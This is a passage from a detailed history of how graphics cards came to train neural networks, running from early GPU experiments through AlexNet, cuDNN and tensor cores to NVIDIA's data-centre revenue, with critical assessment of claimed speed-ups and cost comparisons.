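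Take a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons. Its weights form a matrix *W* of about 16.8 million numbers. Programs usually process a batch of examples together, say 128, which form a second matrix *X* with one column per example. One training step then takes three matrix products:

1. **Forward.** The program computes *WX*, which gives every neuron's sum for every example. This takes 4,096 × 4,096 × 128 multiplications and about as many additions, or 4.3 billion operations.
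2. **Backward to the inputs.** By now the program knows how the error would change if each output of this layer changed. It multiplies those figures by *W* with its rows and columns swapped, and gets the same information about the layer's inputs, which it needs for the layer before. This takes another 4.3 billion operations.
3. **Backward to the weights.** It multiplies the same figures by *X* with its rows and columns swapped, and learns how the error depends on each weight. This also takes 4.3 billion operations.

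The whole step requires about 13 billion operations. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) reports tests in which a GTX 680 gaming card multiplied matrices at 1.08 teraflops. At that speed, the step would take about 12 milliseconds.

Batch size matters as much as layer size. The forward product involves about 17.8 million numbers, counting weights, inputs and results, so a program that reuses them well can do about 240 operations for each. If it processed one example at a time, it would do only two operations per weight, and memory speed would limit it, as it does for sparse matrices.

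Copying data to the card is less of a problem in training neural networks than in many scientific programs, because the weights can stay on the card. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) found that multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, with only 0.5 percent of that time spent on arithmetic and the rest on moving data to and from the card. They therefore kept all the weights in the card's memory throughout training and sent the examples over in large groups.

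Training also tolerates rounding errors. Each step uses only a small sample of the examples, so its estimate of how to change the weights is already rough, and an error in the seventh digit hardly matters. The network also doesn't have to end up with one particular set of weights, as long as it gives good answers on new examples.

Precision can still be too low, because training adds many small changes to each weight. Suppose a step adds 0.000005 to a weight of 1. In ATI's 24-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.000015, so the sum rounds back to 1 and the change is lost. In the 32-bit format, the next number is about 1.0000001, so the change is kept. Game developers had wanted 32-bit numbers for their own reasons, and these were precise enough for neural networks too.

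### The first experiments, 2004 to 2006

Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, wanted to find text in pictures. Their network examined an 11-by-11-pixel window around each pixel and decided whether that pixel was part of a letter. They gathered many windows into one matrix, so that each layer became a matrix product, which they computed with shaders. The GPU was about 20 times faster than a CPU, though they did not describe the CPU or its program. Preparing textures took nearly nine tenths of the GPU's time. They used the GPU only to run a network that was already trained. Others, including Bohn and Rolfes, were also putting neural networks on graphics cards, as Gauntt (2010) describes.

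Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005) trained a neural network on a GPU in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*. Buck was the Brook developer who went on to lead CUDA. The three first considered other machine learning methods, including decision trees and support vector machines, but rejected them because those methods needed to read memory too often. Neural networks seemed "particularly well suited" to the GPU, provided that the weights stayed on the card.

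Their network had two layers and learned to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images. With 1,000 neurons in its hidden layer (the one between input and output), a GeForce 6800 Ultra trained it 3.3 times faster than their own program did on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. But Intel's mathematics library made training on the same Pentium 2.2 times faster, which reduces the GPU's lead to a factor of about 1.5. With 200 hidden neurons, the Pentium with Intel's library was faster than the GPU. One likely reason is that they updated the weights after every example, so the GPU could rarely reuse the weights it fetched.

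They also tried an ATI Radeon X800, which was about twice as fast as the NVIDIA card. But it used only 24-bit numbers, so the network trained on it made about twice as many errors as one trained on the CPU. The 32-bit NVIDIA card matched the CPU's accuracy.

Steinkraus and his co-authors argued for GPUs on cost and ease of upgrading as well as speed. They wrote that special hardware for machine learning usually "ends up in disaster", because it was expensive, badly documented and obsolete within a few years. One of them had seen or joined several such projects. A good graphics card cost $200–500, and a newer card would run the same program faster. Supercomputer builders had moved to commodity processors for much the same reasons.

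The computation in a convolutional network had to be rearranged before it could run as ordinary matrix multiplication. In such a network, each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image, and the program slides the same small set of weights, called a filter, across the whole picture. In *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (2006), Chellapilla, Puri and Simard of Microsoft Research copied each patch into a column of one large matrix and made each filter a row of another. The program had to store many pixels several times, but it could then use matrix multiplication for both training and recognition. On character recognition, a tuned matrix library on the CPU made their program 2.4 to 3.0 times faster, and a GPU made it 3.1 to 4.1 times faster, so the GPU was only about a third faster than the tuned CPU program.

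### Larger networks, 2009 to 2011

CUDA and bigger chips changed the results. Raina and his co-authors at Stanford used a GPU to train restricted Boltzmann machines, two-layer networks that learn patterns from unlabelled data, and stacked them into deep belief networks. Their comparison was more careful than most because the CPU program used both cores and the faster of two tuned matrix libraries, and the GPU's times included copying. The GPU was 12.9 times faster on their smallest network, with about 590,000 weights, and 72.6 times faster on the largest, with 45 million.

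The difference between the chips alone can hardly explain the larger figure. The peak speeds that Intel's engineers gave in 2010 imply that a GTX 280 could do at most about 18 times as much single-precision arithmetic as two cores of a Core i7. From the smallest network to the largest, the number of weights grew 76-fold and the GPU's running time 45-fold, but the CPU's running time grew 252-fold. Something made the CPU program disproportionately slow on large networks, and a better program might have avoided it.

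The researchers still saved a lot of time. The GPU could process a million examples with the largest network in 29 minutes, compared with almost 35 hours on the CPU. They estimated that a four-layer network with 100 million weights would take about a day instead of several weeks; the largest of the four earlier deep belief networks they listed had 3.8 million weights. They wrote that GPUs had "the potential to revolutionize the applicability of deep unsupervised learning methods". NVIDIA's market estimate from later that year did not list machine learning as a separate category.

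Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), at the research institute IDSIA in Lugano, asked in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* whether researchers needed new kinds of network. They trained a plain network with the standard method from the 1980s, but made it much bigger. To get enough examples, they slightly deformed the training digits in new ways before every pass. Their best network had 12 million weights and misread 35 of 10,000 test digits, fewer than any previously published method. It trained for 114.5 hours on a GTX 280. They reported that the GPU was 40 times faster than a CPU, so the same training would have taken about six months on a CPU.

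The 40-fold figure probably overstates the GPU's advantage. The group updated the weights after every image, so the speed depended mostly on memory, and the GTX 280's memory was only 4.7 times faster than the Intel Core i7's. Their CPU was an older model, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. They concluded that faster hardware might matter more than better algorithms and programs.

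Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) moved on to convolutional networks and photographs of objects in *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*. One pass through the training images took 35 minutes on a GPU and more than 35 hours on a CPU. Their program ran two to three times faster on a GTX 480, which used the Fermi design, than on a GTX 285. They also credited Fermi with simplifying the code, since they relied on its new cache instead of managing shared memory by hand. NVIDIA had added that cache for customers with irregular scientific problems, so neural networks had already benefited a little from supercomputing, which later benefited from them in turn.

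| Experiment | GPU | Task | CPU program | GPU speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Jung, 2004 | Radeon 9700 Pro | Finding text, without training | Not described | about 20 |
| Steinkraus and colleagues, 2005 | GeForce 6800 Ultra | Digits | Own code, Pentium 4 | 1.3–3.3 |
| Chellapilla and colleagues, 2006 | A card with pixel shaders | Characters | Basic code | 3.1–4.1 |
| Raina and colleagues, 2009 | GTX 280 | Unlabelled images | Tuned library, two cores | 12.9–72.6 |
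| Cireşan and colleagues, 2010 | GTX 280 | Digits | Core 2 Quad | 40 |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2011 | GTX 480 and 580 | Digits and objects | Compiler-optimized code | 10–60 |

### Why few people noticed

These experiments appeared in journals and at conferences on pattern recognition, documents, handwriting and machine learning, and even specialists seem to have known only some of them. Raina and his colleagues cited two earlier uses of GPUs in machine learning, a support vector machine and Microsoft's convolutional network. In 2011 Cireşan's group listed three earlier GPU versions of convolutional networks. Reference lists are never complete, but these suggest that the field was very small.

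Neural networks were also out of fashion. According to Cireşan, more complex methods had always seemed to beat plain networks on MNIST, and the trend was toward ever more elaborate support vector machines. Adding layers did not seem to help either. During training, the signal used to adjust the weights tends to shrink as it passes backward through each layer, so the early layers of a deep network hardly learn. A proper test could take weeks or months on a CPU, so researchers could not easily tell whether deep networks failed or just needed more training.

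Most collections of labelled images were small too, typically tens of thousands of pictures, so a large network had little to learn from. Researchers often cut down their networks and data further so that training would finish in a reasonable time. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) suspected that this was partly why networks had learned to detect only simple things like edges. If so, the problem sustained itself, because slow training kept networks small and their results gave people little reason to look for faster hardware.

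### The 2012 ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million labelled photographs from the web. Its yearly contest used about 1.2 million of them for training, in 1,000 categories such as "leopard" and "cherry". A program could name five categories for each test image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

The 2012 winners were Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton of the University of Toronto, who described their network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The network, AlexNet, had 60 million weights in five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. They trained it on two NVIDIA GTX 580 gaming cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. Going through the training images about 90 times took five to six days.

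The network ran on two cards because it was too big for one. Each card held half of the filters in every convolutional layer. In layers two, four and five, filters took input only from their own card, while neurons in layer three and the fully connected layers took input from both. The cards could copy data directly from each other's memory, and restricting this to certain layers limited the time they spent on it. The two-card network had a top-5 error 1.2 percentage points lower than a one-card network with half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers, and trained slightly faster. In every run, the first-layer filters on one card came to respond mainly to colour, while those on the other largely ignored it.

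| Entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| One network | 18.2% |
| Average of five networks | 16.4% |
| Average of seven networks (the winning entry) | 15.3% |
| Second-best team | 26.2% |

Reaching the well-known figure of 15.3 percent thus took more than one week on two cards. Training five of the networks would have taken about a month on one pair of cards, and the other two were first trained on the whole of ImageNet. But a single network would also have won easily. The runner-up combined several classifiers that used features designed by people, while AlexNet learned features from the pixels.

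Krizhevsky and his co-authors did not time a CPU version, but a rough estimate of the GPUs' contribution is possible. According to Kris Yotam's wiki, the forward pass takes 1.43 billion operations per image, and a GTX 580 cost $500 and had a peak speed of 1.58 teraflops. If the backward pass takes twice as much work as the forward pass, training took about 4.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. Over five and a half days, the two cards therefore averaged just under one teraflops, or about 31 percent of their combined peak. A Core i7-960 running constantly at its peak of 102 gigaflops would have needed about 53 days, and a real program would have taken longer.

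The supercomputer Titan performed that many operations, in double precision, in about 26 seconds of its Linpack run. Large laboratories had more than enough computing power to train such a network, but hardly anyone there was thinking of doing so.

The result depended on training techniques and data as well as GPUs. In one test, a smaller network learned six times faster with a function that replaces negative sums with zero than with the traditional S-shaped curve. A technique called dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons in some layers at each step, kept the network from merely memorizing its training images. Without a collection as large as ImageNet, a network of this size would have had too little to learn from. Still, the Toronto team wrote that memory and training time were the main limits on the network's size, and that their results could improve "simply by waiting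 for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". They also published their GPU code, so other groups did not have to write their own.

### Google's 16,000 cores and Stanford's GPUs

Google had shown a few months earlier that a large network could also be trained on ordinary processors, given enough of them. Le and his co-authors used 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 CPU cores to train a network with a billion weights for three days on 10 million frames from YouTube videos. The network learned to reproduce each frame from a limited set of features, and some of its neurons came to respond to particular things, although none of the frames were labelled. The best neuron for faces distinguished them from other images with 81.7 percent accuracy, compared with 64.8 percent for always answering "no face". Another neuron responded to cats, and Markoff's (2012) *New York Times* article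 *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat?* made the network famous.

One copy of the network took up 169 machines. Google ran five copies on different parts of the data, and they exchanged updates through a group of servers that held the current weights. If one machine was slow, only its own copy had to wait. WIRED's *The Hot Yet Little-Known Trend That’ll Supercharge AI* (2015) reported that Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who worked on the project, found that server failures still slowed the work, because they happen every day among 1,000 machines. In 2012, Google still planned to scale up its systems to train larger networks.

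Ng had also worked on Stanford's 2009 GPU experiments. In 2013 he, Adam Coates and others at Stanford, with Bryan Catanzaro of NVIDIA, used GPUs to repeat much of Google's experiment. Their full cluster had 16 servers, each with four GTX 680 gaming cards.

The main difficulty was getting the servers to exchange data quickly enough. A card could compute the changes to 250 million weights in milliseconds per image, but sending those weights, about a gigabyte of data, to another server over ordinary Ethernet would take at least eight seconds. The group therefore used InfiniBand, a fast network common in supercomputers, which could send them in about 0.14 seconds at its top speed of 56 gigabits per second. They also used MPI, the standard software for passing messages between the nodes of a supercomputer. The "COTS HPC" in their title stands for commodity off-the-shelf high-performance computing,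 and the machine was much like the clusters that scientists had been building since the 1990s, with gaming cards added.

Their first GPU code reached only 300 gigaflops per card, because each neuron in Google's design took input from a small window of the picture, which made the matrix of weights sparse. The group then changed the network by arranging the neurons in blocks that shared a window. This turned the work into many dense matrix products and raised the speed to between 700 and 885 gigaflops. Researchers who simulate the atmosphere have much less freedom to rearrange their problem to suit the chip.

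| | Google, 2012 | Stanford, smaller network | Stanford, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 billion | 1.8 billion | 11.2 billion |
| Machines | 1,000 | 3 | 16 |
| Processors | 16,000 CPU cores | 12 GPUs | 64 GPUs |
| Training time | 3 days | a couple of days | about 3 days |
| Best neuron's accuracy on faces | 81.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |

Coates and colleagues said their larger network was 6.5 times as big as the previous record holder, a different Google network. That network had 1.7 billion weights, according to an NVIDIA announcement reprinted by NikKTech. To the group's surprise, their larger network was slightly worse than their smaller one at recognizing faces, bodies and cats. They had shown that many more people could afford to train huge networks, but they did not yet know how to make good use of the extra size.

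### How fair was NVIDIA's cost comparison?

In slides from October 2014, Orlotti, a sales director at NVIDIA, set the two systems side by side:

| | Google Brain | Stanford AI Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 1,000 | 3 |
| Processors | 2,000 CPUs | 12 GPUs |
| "Cores" | 16,000 | 18,432 |
| Power | 600 kilowatts | 4 kilowatts |
| Cost | $5,000,000 | $33,000 |

Jen-Hsun Huang presented a similar comparison, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia GPUs Can Outperform Google Brain*. The comparison implies that GPUs did the same job for about 1/150 of the money and power.

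The prices are uncertain, because Coates and his co-authors gave none. In June 2013 The Register, citing *Wired*, put Google's hardware at about $1 million and Stanford's at about $20,000, a ratio of 50. The $20,000 probably refers to the three-server system, because the 64 cards in all 16 servers would have cost $32,000 at $500 each. NVIDIA's estimate for Google's machines was five times The Register's, but it works out to $5,000 per server, which is not an absurd price.

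Comparing core counts makes the two systems look more alike than they were. A CPU core is a complete processor that does several operations at once, while a CUDA core is a single arithmetic unit. If Google's 16,000 cores were about as fast as those of a Core i7-960, they had a combined peak of roughly 400 teraflops. The 12 GPUs multiplied matrices at about 13 teraflops. In theory, Google's system could do around 30 times as much arithmetic per second, but it took about as long as the GPU system.

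So the comparison mostly measures how inefficiently Google's program used its machines, and perhaps how much more work it did. Google trained all the layers together, while the Stanford group trained them one after another, and the two groups may have gone through the pictures a different number of times. Google's five copies had to coordinate over a network much slower than InfiniBand, and its software had to work on machines that Google had bought for other purposes.

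A fairer test would also give the CPUs a fast network and a well-tuned program. An eight-core CPU of that speed peaks at about 204 gigaflops, so about 64 of them would match the 12 GPUs. At NVIDIA's figures of $5,000 and 600 watts per two-CPU server, they would cost $160,000 and draw 19 kilowatts. The GPUs would still be about five times better on both price and power. This estimate favors the CPUs because it assumes they reach their peak speed, but a factor of five describes the difference between the chips much more accurately than 150.

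Google already had more computers than Ng needed, so it did not spend $5 million on the experiment that found cats. If a server lasts three years, three days on 1,000 of them uses up about $14,000 of their purchase price, even at NVIDIA's figure. A university had no such machines to borrow. A professor with a $33,000 grant could either buy a few GPU servers or not do the experiment at all, and in that sense NVIDIA's comparison was fair.

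### Companies using GPUs by the end of 2013

NVIDIA (2013) announced the Stanford network at a supercomputing conference in Leipzig in June 2013, and said GPUs would greatly improve speech, image and video recognition. Nuance, which makes speech recognition software, was already training its networks on GPUs.

Such customers were still a small part of the business. Orlotti's slides include NVIDIA's estimate of its markets for fiscal 2014, which ended that January, and the breakdown appears to cover Tesla. Supercomputing accounted for 23 percent, universities and research for 15, defence and other federal customers for 13, and oil and gas for 12. "Consumer web" companies, which were not in the 2009 estimate, accounted for 6 percent. If Tesla's revenue was still near the $273 million estimated for the year before, their share was about $16 million.

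Some of those companies were not using neural networks. Under machine learning and data analytics, the slides list database queries, search ranking and product recommendations as well as speech and image recognition. They also include automatic tagging in Creative Cloud, Adobe's collection of design software, but do not give the date when Adobe began using GPUs for it. On the other hand, the breakdown probably misses much of the research, because the groups in Toronto, Lugano and Stanford all used GeForce cards instead of Tesla.

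## When did NVIDIA notice deep learning, and what did it change?

NVIDIA's researchers were working on deep learning by about 2012. Jen-Hsun Huang described it to shareholders as a new market in April 2014, and by March 2015 he was tying almost every new product to it. Chips with features for neural networks followed in 2016 and 2017. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue did not exceed its gaming revenue over a full year until FY2023.

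### The breakfast and Catanzaro's project

The usual story begins in 2010, when Bill Dally, by then NVIDIA's chief scientist, had breakfast with Andrew Ng, whom he knew from Stanford. Dally has recalled that Ng told him about using thousands of CPUs to find cats in pictures from the internet. Dally thought GPUs could do the job with far fewer machines, and asked Bryan Catanzaro of NVIDIA's research group to work with Ng. Their collaboration produced the 2013 paper that repeated much of Google's cat experiment on a few GPU servers.

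Dally told this story years later, and the date is doubtful. Google's experiment with 16,000 cores dates from 2011 at the earliest, so either the breakfast was later than 2010 or Ng was describing an earlier stage of his work. Ng already knew that GPUs could train neural networks, since he had co-written Stanford's 2009 paper on it. NVIDIA's *Computing for the Most Demanding Users*, a company brochure from 2016, dates the start of the joint work to 2012. The 2013 paper, which Catanzaro co-wrote, is firmer evidence than either recollection.

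Even if the latest of these dates is right, some of NVIDIA's researchers noticed deep learning before it appeared in the company's investor documents. Huang's April 2013 letter to stakeholders did not mention neural networks.

### The cuDNN library

In 2014 NVIDIA released cuDNN, a library of ready-made deep learning routines that other programs can call. Scientists had long relied on a library called BLAS for matrix multiplication and similar operations, but there was no equivalent for neural networks. Each research group wrote its own GPU code and had to retune it for every new generation of chips.

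*cuDNN* (Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) describes a library of routines for convolution (sliding filters across an image), pooling (shrinking an image by combining neighbouring values) and the simple functions that neurons apply to their sums. With cuDNN and NVIDIA's version of BLAS, a researcher could train a standard convolutional network without writing any parallel code. Five of the paper's authors worked at NVIDIA. Another, Catanzaro, had already moved to the Chinese search company Baidu.

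Convolution takes most of the time in training such a network. Microsoft's researchers had turned it into matrix multiplication in 2006 by copying each patch of the image into a column of a large matrix. The trouble with this method is the memory it needs, as one of the layers that NVIDIA used for testing shows:

- **Input:** 128 images, each with 96 channels of 64 by 64 values, or about 50 million numbers. They take up 0.2 gigabytes.
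- **Patches:** each filter covers 9 by 9 values in all 96 channels, so one patch holds 7,776 numbers. The filter fits into 56 by 56 positions on each image, which makes 401,408 patches in all.
- **Large matrix:** 7,776 × 401,408 is about 3.1 billion numbers, or 12.5 gigabytes. That is 62 times the size of the input and would nearly fill the memory of a Tesla K40, NVIDIA's best computing card of the time.

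cuDNN avoided this by never storing the whole matrix. NVIDIA's matrix routine already worked through its inputs in small tiles, much like the shared-memory method that CUDA programmers learned in 2007. cuDNN calculated which pixels belonged in each tile and assembled the tile in on-chip memory just before the GPU needed it. This took some extra arithmetic to find the pixels, but no extra graphics memory.

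Adding cuDNN to Caffe, a popular deep learning program from Berkeley, gave a modest speed-up of 36 percent on a standard network. On typical convolutional layers, cuDNN ran at 0.8 to 2.25 times the speed of cuda-convnet2, a carefully tuned program by Alex Krizhevsky of the AlexNet team. cuDNN did best with small batches of images, where cuda-convnet2 was weak. These figures are more informative than the hundredfold claims of earlier years because they compare one good GPU program with another.

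The labour that cuDNN saved probably mattered more. NVIDIA's engineers now did the tuning once for everybody. Chetlur and colleagues ran the same layers on a Tesla K40 and on a GTX 980, a newer gaming card whose peak speed was only 15 percent higher. The layer in the example above ran 64 percent faster on the GTX 980, and users did not have to change their code. Chetlur and colleagues noted that others could write similar routines for other kinds of chip, but cuDNN ran only on NVIDIA's GPUs, so users of each program that adopted it had another reason to buy them.

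By then GPUs were normal in the field. Most entries in the 2014 ImageNet contest used them to run deep neural networks.

### Who bought Tesla in fiscal 2014?

NVIDIA's sales figures gave it little reason to put deep learning first. Orlotti's slides divide what appear to be NVIDIA's Tesla sales for FY2014 among nine groups of customers. The 2009 column shows NVIDIA's estimate of the total available market, so the two columns compare what NVIDIA had hoped for with what it apparently sold.

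| Customers | Share of 2009 market estimate | Share in FY2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputing | 18% | 23% |
| Universities and research | 13% | 15% |
| Defence and federal | 22% | 13% |
| Oil and gas | 27% | 12% |
| Medical instruments | not listed | 11% |
| Media and entertainment | not listed | 9% |
| Engineering and manufacturing | not listed | 7% |
| Consumer web | not listed | 6% |
| Finance | 20% | 4% |

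Finance was the biggest disappointment. In late 2009, Andy Keane expected banks to take another year or so to adopt GPUs, but four years later finance was the smallest group on the list. Supercomputing and universities, which NVIDIA had expected to be the two smallest markets, were the two largest.

The total was also smaller than NVIDIA had forecast. According to NVIDIA's *2014 Annual Review* (2014), revenue from high-performance computing and data centres had grown by more than 60 percent a year for four years, to "nearly $200 million". NVIDIA also reported record Tesla sales for FY2014. If the $200 million includes all Tesla sales, Tesla brought in less than that in FY2013. Its sales had grown 37 percent that year, so they must have been below about $146 million in FY2012, well short of the $200 million that Keane had expected.

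On these figures, consumer web companies spent about $12 million on Tesla in FY2014, or 0.3 percent of NVIDIA's total revenue of $4.13 billion.

### Speeches and letters, 2014 to 2016

When NVIDIA (2014) reported its annual results on 12 February 2014, it did not mention machine learning. It described the new Tesla K40 as an accelerator for "supercomputing and big data analytics".

Huang gave the subject much more attention six weeks later. On 25 March he opened NVIDIA's annual GPU conference with a speech of about 100 minutes, which Lal Shimpi (2014) recorded almost minute by minute in *NVIDIA GTC 2014 Keynote Live Blog*. Huang spent about 17 minutes on neural networks. He compared Google's $5 million system with Stanford's $33,000 one, then showed a network learning to recognize breeds of dog. When Lal Shimpi wrote that the machine learning discussion was ending, one reader commented, "And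 much rejoicing was had." The rest of the speech covered a new chip design, a $3,000 graphics card, simulated water, remote desktops and a self-driving Audi.

Huang spoke to investors the same day. His last substantive slide, reproduced in Huang (2014), in *NVIDIA Business Overview*, listed four markets that NVIDIA had opened:

| Product | Size of the market, according to the slide |
|---|---|
| GeForce and Tegra for gaming | about $100 billion |
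| Tegra for cars | about 100 million cars |
| GRID for office workers | about 500 million workers |
| Tesla for machine learning | "Big Data Grows 5X in 5 yrs" |

Machine learning came last, and it was the only market for which Huang did not count customers, products or dollars. He instead measured the growth of the world's data, which does not show how much anyone would pay to analyse it. NVIDIA now included machine learning, which it had not done in 2009, but it still had no customer budgets to count.

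Observers did not single out deep learning either. Maher, a graphics industry analyst, reported on both events in *GTC 2014 Features New Technology and New Partnerships for Nvidia* (2014). She covered cars, games and virtual desktops at length, writing that "Nvidia just loves cars these days," but did not mention machine learning.

Huang was bolder in his letter to stakeholders that April, calling machine learning "an exciting new field" that had emerged for NVIDIA's GPUs during the year. Computers could learn from the hundreds of millions of photos people uploaded each day to improve search and product recommendations, and he wrote that this "could potentially require millions of our GPUs." A million GPUs at roughly $3,000 each, the price of a Tesla in earlier years, would have brought in $3 billion, about 15 times what NVIDIA was earning from supercomputing and data centres together. The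 letter was NVIDIA's clearest forecast yet to its shareholders of the eventual market. Still, in the part about data centres, Huang put GRID first, the Tesla business in science and energy second, and machine learning third.

NVIDIA's emphasis had shifted by its next annual results, in February 2015. Huang said that Tesla was "helping to ignite the deep learning revolution", though he mentioned games, cars and GRID first (NVIDIA, 2015). The company described its new Tesla K80 as a product for machine learning, data analytics and high-performance computing, in that order.

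At the conference in March 2015, Huang announced a new GPU, "a very fast box", a plan for future chips and a computer for self-driving cars, adding "and deep learning" to the title of each announcement. Tom's Hardware listed the four titles in *Nvidia's GTC 2015 Keynote* (2015) and asked, "See a trend?" The GPU was the GeForce Titan X, a $999 gaming card. The box was the DIGITS DevBox, a $15,000 computer for deep learning researchers, according to Digital Engineering 24/7. An NVIDIA representative told HPCwire (2015) that the Titan X was for "a deep learning type customer" and that the company had other products for people who needed double precision.

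NVIDIA's *2015 Annual Review* (2015) names ten companies that used its GPUs for deep learning, including Google, Facebook, Baidu and Microsoft. It still opens by calling NVIDIA "the world leader in visual computing" and the GPU the "visual cortex" of modern computers. In its 2016 brochure, NVIDIA wrote that people increasingly knew it as "the AI computing company", and divided its history into PC graphics (1996), GPU computing (2006) and AI computing (2016).

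Huang publicly recognized the opportunity in deep learning in spring 2014 and made it central a year later, before it had earned NVIDIA much money. In the year after the 2015 speech, data-centre revenue grew only slightly, to $339 million, while gaming brought in $2.8 billion. These figures understate deep learning's contribution, because the Titan X cards that researchers bought were GeForce products, which NVIDIA would normally have counted as gaming.

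### Half precision in Pascal

The GPUs that trained AlexNet had no features designed for neural networks. NVIDIA's first major change was faster arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, known as half precision or FP16. Two of these numbers fit in the space of one 32-bit number, so a GPU core can process them in pairs, and the same memory can hold and deliver twice as many.

The disadvantage of 16-bit numbers is coarse rounding. They have only about three significant decimal digits, and the next value above 1 is roughly 1.001, so small changes to the weights are lost even more easily than in ATI's 24-bit format. Programmers could avoid this with mixed precision, keeping the weights in 32 bits and making 16-bit copies for the multiplications. The small changes then add up correctly, while most of the arithmetic runs at the higher speed.

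NVIDIA's published plans suggest that it decided to promote half precision (FP16) between October 2014 and March 2015. In March 2014 Huang introduced a future design called Pascal, with memory chips stacked beside the processor and NVLink, a fast connection between GPUs. The live blog of that speech did not list half precision among the features, and neither did the plan that Orlotti showed in October. NVIDIA had added it by March 2015. AnandTech's *NVIDIA GTC 2015 Keynote Live Blog* (2015) called FP16 "quite imprecise" but noted that NVIDIA seemed convinced it would be useful for neural networks. According to the blog, NVIDIA already had the feature in Tegra X1, its latest mobile chip. The phone and tablet business never became what Huang had promised investors in 2011, but some of its engineering seems to have helped with deep learning.

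Huang said Pascal would be ten times as fast as the existing design, Maxwell, at deep learning. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Talks Titan X, Next-Gen Pascal, Deep Learning And Elon Musk* (2015), he expected up to a fivefold gain from mixed precision and stacked memory, and as much as tenfold only when several GPUs were linked with NVLink. The Tesla P100, the first Pascal product, came out in 2016 with a peak of about 21 teraflops in half precision, three times the Titan X's 7 teraflops in single precision.

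NVIDIA also began to sell complete computers for this work. The DGX-1 of 2016 held eight P100s joined by NVLink and cost $129,000. The company advertised it as an "AI supercomputer in a box" that had the power of a 250-node HPC cluster and could cut training from weeks to days. For its own use, NVIDIA built SATURNV from 124 DGX-1s, or 992 GPUs.

### Tensor cores in Volta

The next design, Volta, changed the arithmetic units themselves. An ordinary CUDA core multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Volta kept these cores and added 640 tensor cores, each of which works on small matrices. In one clock cycle, a tensor core computes

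*D* = *A* × *B* + *C*

where all four are matrices with 4 rows and 4 columns. *A* and *B* hold 16-bit numbers, while *C* and *D* can hold 32-bit numbers so that rounding errors do not build up in the sums.

Each of the 16 entries in *D* takes four multiplications and four additions, so one step is 128 operations. At Volta's clock speed of about 1.455 GHz, the peak speeds are:

| | Units | Operations per unit per cycle | Peak speed |
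|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA cores, 32-bit | 5,120 | 2 | 15 teraflops |
| Tensor cores, mixed precision | 640 | 128 | 119 teraflops |

NVIDIA rounded the second figure to 120 teraflops in a 2017 presentation, which also gave the chip 21 billion transistors.

Tensor cores save energy as well as time, mainly because they move less data. To do the same 64 multiplications and additions one by one, CUDA cores would read three numbers for each, or 192 in all. A tensor core reads the 48 numbers in *A*, *B* and *C* once and uses each entry of *A* and *B* four times. Programmers had reduced data movement in the same way since the early 2000s by multiplying matrices in blocks, and NVIDIA had now built the smallest block into the circuits. The chip also needs fewer instructions for the same amount of arithmetic.

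A tensor core is useful only for work that involves multiplying matrices. NVIDIA could justify giving chip space to 640 of them only if many customers spent most of their time on that operation, and people who trained neural networks did.

NVIDIA also changed which customers it sold to first. In 2006, the first buyers of the G80 were gamers. Fortune (2018) reported that NVIDIA had initially sold its limited supply of Volta chips only to corporate customers, for machine learning and related work, and made gamers wait.

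### Data-centre revenue from FY2015 to 2026

The table shows amounts in billions of dollars, drawn from NVIDIA's annual and quarterly results. The FY2015 figure is an estimate that applies the 53 percent growth given in the 2015 review to the previous year's "nearly $200 million."

| Fiscal year | Data centre | Gaming | Data centre's share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2015 | about 0.3 | 2.1 | 6% |
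| FY2016 | 0.34 | 2.8 | 7% |
| FY2017 | 0.83 | 4.1 | 12% |
| FY2018 | 1.9 | 5.5 | 20% |
| FY2019 | 2.9 | 6.2 | 25% |
| FY2020 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 27% |
| FY2021 | 6.7 | 7.8 | 40% |
| FY2022 | 10.6 | 12.5 | 39% |
| **FY2023** | **15.0** | **9.1** | **56%** |
| FY2024 | 47.5 | 10.4 | 78% |
| FY2025 | 115.2 | 11.4 | 88% |
| FY2026 | 193.7 | below 22.2 | 90% |
| FY2027, first nine months | 271.8 | below 21.8 | 93% |

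Growth accelerated in FY2017, when data-centre revenue rose 145 percent. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2017 Results* attributed the fourth quarter's increase to deep learning, cloud and virtualized computing, and sales of the DGX-1. By spring 2017 the data centre was NVIDIA's second-largest business. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces Earnings for Q1 FY 2018* noted that two years earlier the company had not discussed data-centre revenue.

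NVIDIA's data-centre revenue first exceeded its gaming revenue for a full year in FY2023, which ended in January 2023, partly because gaming revenue fell by 27 percent. Data-centre revenue more than tripled in FY2024, after OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off a rush to build similar systems.

The category has never measured AI alone, and its contents have changed:

- **GRID and DGX:** in FY2017 the segment included Tesla, GRID and the DGX-1. Some of the early revenue therefore came from virtual desktops, and some from supercomputers.
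- **Networking:** in April 2020 NVIDIA bought Mellanox, which made InfiniBand and other network equipment for data centres. Its sales account for part of the jump in FY2021. They also explain why data centres briefly passed gaming in the quarter that ended in July 2020, by $1.75 billion to $1.65 billion. Mellanox supplied roughly 30 percent of the data-centre figure, so without it gaming would still have been ahead.
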